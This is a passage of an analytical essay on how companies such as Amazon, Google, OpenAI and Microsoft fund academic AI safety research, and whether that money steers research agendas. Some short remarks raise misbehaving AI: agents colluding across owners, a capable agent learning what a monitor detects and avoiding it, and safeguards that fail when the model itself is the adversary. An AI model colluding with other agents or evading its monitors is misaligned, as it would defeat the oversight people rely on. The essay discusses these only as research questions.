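OpenAI gave £5.6 million ($7.5 million), about a fifth of the total. Microsoft joined at the same time, but the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives no figure for its share. Amazon's known contribution is up to £5 million in cloud credits, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, which mentions no Amazon cash and does not make clear whether the credits were part of the original £15 million. Anthropic also supplies computing,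 according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

Amazon's credits are capped at £5 million, or $6.7 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used. That maximum is more than the estimated cash value of all the awards on the main ARA list for fall 2025 combined. But the credits presumably cost Amazon less than their face value, and researchers can't use them to pay students.

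In February 2026 the institute promised to open applications for the next round that summer. By mid-August it said on its website that a similar program was unlikely in 2026, though it still expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason for the change.

**The multi-agent safety fund** is the newest. Its backers are the Cooperative AI Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and ARIA, a British government research agency, with support from Google's charitable arm. The announcement doesn't break down the $10 million by donor. Researchers could apply for one- or two-year grants of up to $300,000, or of $300,000 to $1 million. Schmidt Sciences manages the applications. It says its own AI safety program had awarded more than $10 million to 27 projects by mid-2025.

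The fund is for research on interactions among many AI agents with different owners. Agents that are each safe alone might still collude, or set off a chain of reactions that none of their owners wanted. Applications closed on August 8, 2026, and the backers planned to tell applicants their decisions in the autumn.

### Why ordinary company calls favor near-term problems

The most likely reason is that the people who sponsor a call want help with their own problems. Amazon names many of its calls after parts of its business, such as AWS, Alexa and devices, and applicants to its 2026 agentic AI call had to list the AWS tools they would use. Google scores proposals partly on their fit with its current interests. This evidence is circumstantial, since it doesn't show whose budget pays for the awards. OpenAI's grants fit the same pattern. They were for the Superalignment team's problems, and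 the people OpenAI credits on the announcement include that team's leaders, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever. The program apparently ended when the team did.

Commercial incentives also favor work on near-term problems. Stopping prompt injection improves a company's product this year, while a method for overseeing superhuman systems would help all developers, including the company's competitors, at some unknown date. The Cooperative AI Foundation similarly justifies its fund by saying it expects market forces to solve some multi-agent problems but not others.

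Amazon's fall 2025 Trainium call invited work on superalignment, yet none of the winning projects was clearly about catastrophic risk. The choice of topics therefore can't be the whole explanation.

The size of the awards explains less, because plenty of alignment research costs little enough for small grants to cover. An Amazon award pays for one or two students for a year. The Alignment Project gives grants as small as £50,000 (about $67,000), slightly less than a typical Amazon award. OpenAI's fellowship supported one student for one year, because the company thought that graduate students could often make large contributions. Some companies offer less. In July 2026 Microsoft gave $25,000 to a New York University group that studies the longer-term effects of highly capable AI (NYU, 2026). A month later, the AI developer Thinking Machines Lab offered up to $50,000 in credits and included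 alignment failures among its suggested topics (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). Small awards probably do rule out something like LawZero's project.

Companies also fund alignment through other channels, such as the pooled funds, and do much of the work themselves. OpenAI argues that AI companies are best placed to do research that needs the most advanced models and a lot of computing power, while outsiders can explore theories that don't fit any company's plans. A company that takes this view has less reason to include alignment in a call for proposals about its products.

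However, the timing is wrong for this to be the main cause. Amazon's security call was already about near-term problems in 2020, three years before the AI Safety Fund existed. Amazon's only contribution elsewhere with a published value is its credits for the Alignment Project.

### Is securing today's agents alignment work?

All this assumes that near-term and alignment research are separate, which is open to dispute. The first of the Alignment Project's two problems is how to stop a system from doing harm even when it tries to. Strict limits on what an agent can access do that. A permission check that stops an agent from deleting a company's files on an attacker's hidden instructions would also stop an agent that tried to delete them for its own purposes. The same goes for software that monitors agents. OpenAI included resistance to attacks among the topics for its Superalignment grants.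 It also argues that releasing systems gradually reveals problems early and shows which safeguards work.

This seems right for some security research, but not all of it. Many defenses against prompt injection filter what the agent reads or train it to ignore instructions from strangers. They rely on the agent trying to serve its user, so they would do little against one that wasn't. A capable agent might also work out what a monitor detects and avoid it, and a permission check can't show whether a million lines of code are safe to run. Safeguards matter for alignment only if they would still work when the model itself is the adversary, which is rarely clear from a project's title.

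The fall 2025 ARA count depends heavily on the sorting rule. By the original rule, one of the 64 projects on the main list was about catastrophic-risk alignment. Counting every project on the security or trustworthiness of AI systems would raise that to 11, or 17%, and the estimated cash to at most about $880,000. That count is generous because it includes work on watermarks for language model output, which neither secure nor monitor an agent. Adding the 19 automated reasoning projects not already counted, on the grounds that mathematical proofs are a way to trust code that no person can read, would bring the total to 30 of 64.

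Counting all research on the trustworthiness of AI systems as alignment would also raise other companies' totals, adding nine of the 20 projects under Google's 2025 safety topic and five of the 12 in Microsoft's current program.

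## Does company money steer academic research?

Critics of company funding claim that funders change the results researchers report, that they influence which questions researchers study (agenda influence), and that researchers hold back from criticizing a company that pays them or might. Each claim needs separate evidence. For example, a professor could report her results honestly throughout her career and still let Amazon choose her questions.

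For grants like Amazon's, agenda influence is the most plausible of the three. But most studies so far count ties between companies and academics, which can't show that the ties changed anything.

### Effects on results

The best evidence that funders change results comes from outside computing. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which industry-linked research on drugs and passive smoking tended to favor the industry involved. Nobody seems to have made the same comparison for company-funded AI safety research.

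Company funding can bias the published record without anyone cheating, because a company can fund researchers whose methods already produce results it likes. Suppose one lab tests an AI agent against a fixed list of known attacks, while another hires people to invent new ones. The first lab will usually report that the agent is safer. If the company funds only that lab, the published record will look better for the company.

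The closest case involving a technology company concerns legal research. In 2017 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had paid for academic papers on policy questions that mattered to it. According to a summary by Talking Biz News, the payments ranged from $5,000 to $400,000, and some professors let Google comment on drafts. Paul Heald of the University of Illinois received $18,830 for a copyright paper that didn't mention Google. He called the omission an oversight and denied that the money had influenced him. Fortune (2017) reported that Daniel Crane of the University of Michigan turned down Google's money because he thought it got in the way of objective research. His paper argued against antitrust regulation of search engines, so he reached a conclusion that suited Google without its funding.

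Google disputed a campaign group's related list of papers. In *Responding to the “Campaign for Accountability” report on academic research*, it complained that the group had counted work supported by any organization Google had ever donated to.

Amazon has less to gain from a particular answer in most of the projects it funds. A new cryptographic proof, for example, is useful to the company only if it is correct. The risk of bias is probably greater in projects that test or rank the funder's own products.

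### Effects on the choice of questions

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) counted technology companies' funding ties to computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They searched the professors' websites and CVs for awards from 14 large companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Facebook and OpenAI. Professors counted as working on AI ethics if they had published at least one paper on it between January 2015 and April 2020.

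| Professors | Had direct company funding | Had none | Unknown | Share of those known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% |
| AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% |
| AI ethics | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% |

If past jobs, internships and graduate fellowships are also counted, 32 of the 33 AI ethics professors with known histories had some financial tie. Because some professors' funding is unknown, the true share of AI ethics professors with direct funding could be anywhere from 39% to 71%.

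Abdalla and Abdalla argue that professors who need grants will adjust their research questions to suit the companies offering the money. That is plausible, but the count of professors with company ties doesn't test it. The count included ties from any point in a career, so some of the awards may have come after the research. The AI ethics professors were also no more likely to have company money than AI professors in general, which suggests that companies weren't singling out ethicists.

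The evidence is stronger for tobacco companies, to which the paper compares technology companies. Lawsuits forced the release of documents showing that the tobacco industry's lawyers refused to fund proposals that acknowledged the dangers of smoking. The lawyers preferred projects that blamed lung cancer on something else, such as keeping pet birds. No such documents about AI grant programs seem to be public, and Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove that technology companies intend to influence academics.

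Bak-Coleman and colleagues looked at research topics, which came closer to measuring companies' influence on the research agenda. They collected 295 papers about social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals, then searched public records for the authors' ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft and X. A paper counted as tied if at least one author had worked for, collaborated with or received money from one of these companies within the journal's disclosure period of three to five years. 49% of the papers had ties, but a reader could identify them from the paper itself in only 20%. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had ties.

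The 49% is partly due to a broad definition, since a paper counted if just one co-author had once written a paper with a Microsoft researcher. Only 21% of the individual authors had a tie. But the search also missed a lot of money. When the team checked journal editors' CVs, public records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. Such a search can also easily miss unrestricted gifts, the kind Amazon makes.

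The team sorted the papers into five topics by the works they cited. Company ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on the dynamics of the platforms. This fits the worry that companies prefer studies of users' behavior to studies of their products. It also fits Meta's past grants, which favored research on misinformation.

Even so, Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't tell whether company ties changed what scientists studied or whether companies picked scientists who were already studying those topics. The field might change even if no scientist switched topics, because those with company money can hire more students and write more papers.

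*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) is the most relevant comparison of the AI safety topics that companies and universities study. It used an AI model to classify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies, which did not include Amazon, concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Universities produced most of the research on ethics and bias.

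This seems at odds with the companies' calls for proposals, which mostly favor near-term problems over alignment. The discrepancy arises partly because Strauss and colleagues define alignment broadly enough to include the ordinary training that makes a chatbot follow instructions. Companies may also prefer to do alignment work themselves and pay academics for other things.

The study provides little evidence about grants because it sorted papers by their authors' employers. A Berkeley professor with an Amazon award counts as academic, the same as a colleague who has never taken company money. To test whether funding influences research agendas, someone would have to split the university papers by funding source and follow their authors over time.

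### The NSF–Amazon program

In 2019 the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of university computer science, began a joint program with Amazon on fairness in AI. Each planned to contribute about $10 million over three years, an NSF official said in Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021). NSF's first call for proposals (2019) offered $7.6 million for six to nine projects of $750,000 to $1.25 million each. The smallest grant was more than nine times the cash in a typical Amazon Research Award.

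NSF chose the winners. Amazon could not take part in the review or observe it, and received only summary figures, such as how many proposals got each rating. After NSF decided, Amazon paid its share through its own contract or gift. Amazon's researchers could advise a project only if the project's leaders agreed, and no winner had to use Amazon's products.

In return, Amazon got the same rights as the federal government to inventions from the projects, including free use of the technology, according to Government Technology's *Amazon’s Role in AI Fairness Research Raises Eyebrows*, a reprint of a Seattle Times article. Unlike this public program, Amazon's own awards involve no license. Each team also had to send someone to an annual meeting at Amazon in Seattle.

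Yochai Benkler, a law professor at Harvard, criticized the program in *Nature* in May 2019. AIwire's *NSF Gets Pushback on AI Ethics Research* (2019) reports that he saw it as one of several efforts by technology companies to shape the debate on AI ethics, along with Facebook's funding of an ethics center in Munich. He argued that organizations working to make AI fair must have public funding, and that relying on industry money would corrupt the research. He also wanted governments to make companies share data with publicly funded researchers.

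NSF replied that Amazon had no role in selection, that the results would be open, and that such partnerships give university researchers real-world problems to work on. This is a good answer to the charge that Amazon could reward its friends, but it doesn't fully answer Benkler, whose complaint was also about who defines the problem.

Amazon probably didn't impose fairness as the topic of its partnership with NSF. NSF had funded research on fairness before the partnership, and Brookings' *How the National Science Foundation is taking on fairness in AI* reports that the agency deliberately chose fairness over broader themes such as trustworthiness. However, the wording of the call for proposals did suit the company. According to the call, the projects would lead to "broadened acceptance" of AI systems, which would be an odd goal for someone who wanted to show that a system should not be used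 at all.

One winning project, which Amazon might have found uncomfortable, tested whether members of the public could detect discrimination by pooling data on how an online AI system had treated them. Brookings found no reason to think Amazon had compromised NSF's independence, and none of the grantees it contacted had concerns about the selection. But the selection had favored these grantees, and Brookings discloses that it receives donations from both NSF and Amazon.

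Nicholas Weber of the University of Washington warned that, even with independent selection, researchers who refuse company money on principle might not apply and would then miss a federal program unusually well suited to their work. He told VentureBeat that Amazon should simply have given the money to NSF.

The program funded 21 projects in its first two years. Amazon Science reported 13 more in the final round, in 2022. NSF then planned to support fairness research through its general computer science budget.

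### Criticism, and Luke Stark's refusal

Evidence that company money discourages criticism is hard to collect because researchers who drop a critical project rarely announce it. In one of a few suggestive cases, ProPublica reported that a research center at Stanford University promised not to use Google's money for privacy research, two years after one of the center's researchers had helped uncover privacy violations that led to a $22.5 million fine for Google. Stanford and Google both said the change was unrelated to that research. Google's money was formally an unrestricted gift, so a gift letter without conditions doesn't rule out an understanding about research topics.

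Barry Lynn, a critic of Google, lost his position at New America, a think tank that Google helped fund. Lynn alleged that Google had pressed for his removal, but Google and New America denied it (LSE Impact Blog, 2017).

Luke Stark's case is better documented, but in this one the academic rejected the company. Stark, who studies the social effects of AI at Western University in Ontario, applied for a Google Research Scholar award in late November 2020. He thought Google was building an excellent AI ethics team, according to *Google wants to give researchers money*, a CNN report republished by KTVZ.

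Days later Timnit Gebru, the team's co-leader, left Google after a dispute over a paper on the risks of ever larger language models. Gebru said managers told her to withdraw the paper or take her name off it, and that Google then fired her over an email to colleagues. Google said it had accepted her resignation. It later fired the other co-leader, Margaret Mitchell, for what it called violations of its code of conduct.

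On March 10, 2021, Google offered Stark $60,000 to study how companies were introducing AI that detects emotions. He declined in solidarity with Gebru, Mitchell and their colleagues. Google said it had made more than 6,500 grants to outside researchers over 15 years and that nobody had turned one down before. Vijay Chidambaram of the University of Texas at Austin, who had received $30,000 from Google in 2018, said he would take no more. FAccT, a leading conference on the fairness of AI, suspended Google's sponsorship.

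Google chose Stark's project even though it could well have embarrassed technology companies, so his case is poor evidence that Google avoids funding critics. It does show that some people can refuse company money more easily than others. Stark's department had enough money for him to do without the award, and he said that many researchers couldn't afford to make the same choice.

Counts of researchers' ties to companies can also mislead because of who accepts the funding. If the strongest critics refuse company money or never apply, the grantees will be friendlier to companies than other academics are. A study could then find that funded researchers criticize companies less, even if the money had no effect on anyone who took it.

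### Cloud credits and the capture argument

In *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021), Meredith Whittaker of the Signal Foundation makes a broader argument that doesn't depend on the terms of any grant. She attributes the celebrated advances in AI over the previous decade mainly to data and computing power that a few companies control, not to new scientific ideas. In her view, academics who want to study modern AI therefore depend on those companies, which gives the companies influence over what the public learns about AI and the business behind it.

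The premise about resources has good support. In *The growing influence of industry in AI research*, published in *Science*, Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023) examined both the inputs to AI research, such as computing power, and its outputs. Thompson told MIT Sloan that academics were being priced out. The data that Strauss and colleagues collected also support the premise. Adjusted for shared authorship, the six universities published 3,578 papers on generative AI and the five companies only 1,527, but the companies' papers had about 120,000 citations and the universities' about 79,000. These figures show that companies dominate the field. They don't show that academics changed their research questions as a result, although a lab that can't afford to train a large model can't study the problems that arise during that training.

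Cloud credits fit Whittaker's argument better than cash does. A lab with Amazon credits puts its data and code on Amazon's service, and its students learn Amazon's tools. When the credits run out, the lab has to pay Amazon, apply for more or spend time moving to another service. Credits for the Trainium chip probably make moving harder, since some of the lab's code may not run well on other chips. Researchers who received Microsoft's grants of access to GPT-4 could study the model only in the ways that Azure allowed.

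A company can also withhold data. Outside researchers rarely get records of how people use AI products and what goes wrong. This may be one reason why only 6% of the universities' generative AI papers in Strauss and colleagues' sample covered high-risk areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. The companies' share was only 4% even though they have such records, so lack of access can't be the whole explanation.

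The credits themselves probably add little to this dependence for a lab that also has federal grants and can use its university's computers. A lab that pays its own Amazon bill depends on the company too, and has less money left for students. Ending the credits would therefore leave most of the problem Whittaker describes. Credits also don't always prevent criticism. The social media study has four authors, and two of them belong to a center that has received money and Azure credits from Microsoft, one of the companies they investigated.

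### How good are the replies?

Defenders of company grants point out that unrestricted gifts leave researchers free to publish what they find. This is a serious reply to the claim that company money influences results, but it does little to answer the claim that the money influences what researchers study, because the company has already chosen the topics before it makes the gift. For example, Google has scored proposals partly on their fit with its current interests, and Microsoft researchers wrote the challenges for one fellowship.

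Academics may have chosen their topics before companies funded them. For example, Amazon might pay for a student whose professor has already worked on cryptography for 20 years. If this is usual, company money has little effect on what established professors study. It could affect students more, because a first project can determine what a young researcher becomes expert in. Companies also influence which professors can afford to expand their groups.

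Others argue that company money fills gaps in public funding. Bill Howe of the University of Washington welcomed the NSF–Amazon program as the first expressly about fairness in AI. At the time, the White House was proposing to cut more than $1 billion from NSF's budget of about $8.1 billion. Such gaps are a reason to be glad of the money, but if nobody else would have paid for a project, the company still influenced what was studied by deciding to fund it. That influence may well be good, but it would be harmful if company grants drew researchers away from more important questions or gave governments an excuse to spend less.

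Philanthropic funders shape AI safety research too. Strauss and colleagues argue that concern about existential risk, as well as commercial incentives, has drawn attention away from the everyday harms of AI products, first in companies and later in universities. They don't test whether donations caused this, and their own study received money from three philanthropic organizations. Philanthropic influence doesn't rebut the claim that company money steers research agendas, but it matters when comparing funders, because an academic who gives up an Amazon award may have to take money from a foundation with strong views of its own. Some pooled funds use independent selection, which limits favoritism, but somebody still has to choose the fund's subject.

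### A study that would settle more

The most useful next study would compare applicants who barely won a company award with applicants who barely missed one. Their proposals should be similar in quality, so later differences between the groups would mostly reflect the award. Researchers could follow both groups for five years and measure how many of their papers were on the funder's topics, how many tested the funder's products, and how critical those papers were. If the winners moved toward the funder's topics and the others didn't, that would be good evidence that the award influenced their research agendas. If both groups kept working on the same topics as before, the academics had probably chosen their topics already.

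Amazon would have to provide the names of rejected applicants and its panel's rankings, if the panel makes any. Few rejected proposals in a single cycle would have come close to being funded, so several companies would probably have to pool several years of records. NSF's reviewers already rate proposals, so a parallel study of a purely public program could show whether company money steers researchers more than other money does. The NSF–Amazon program couldn't show this by itself, because every jointly funded project had money from both.

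This design cannot detect whether the call itself changed applicants' plans, because winners and losers alike had already written proposals to suit it. To detect that effect, researchers could study what happens when a company drops a topic, as Amazon did with fairness after 2022 and Google did with safety in 2026. They would compare academics who had worked on the topic and relied on that company's money with academics who had worked on it without such money. The second group is necessary because language models were changing almost everyone's research at the same time.
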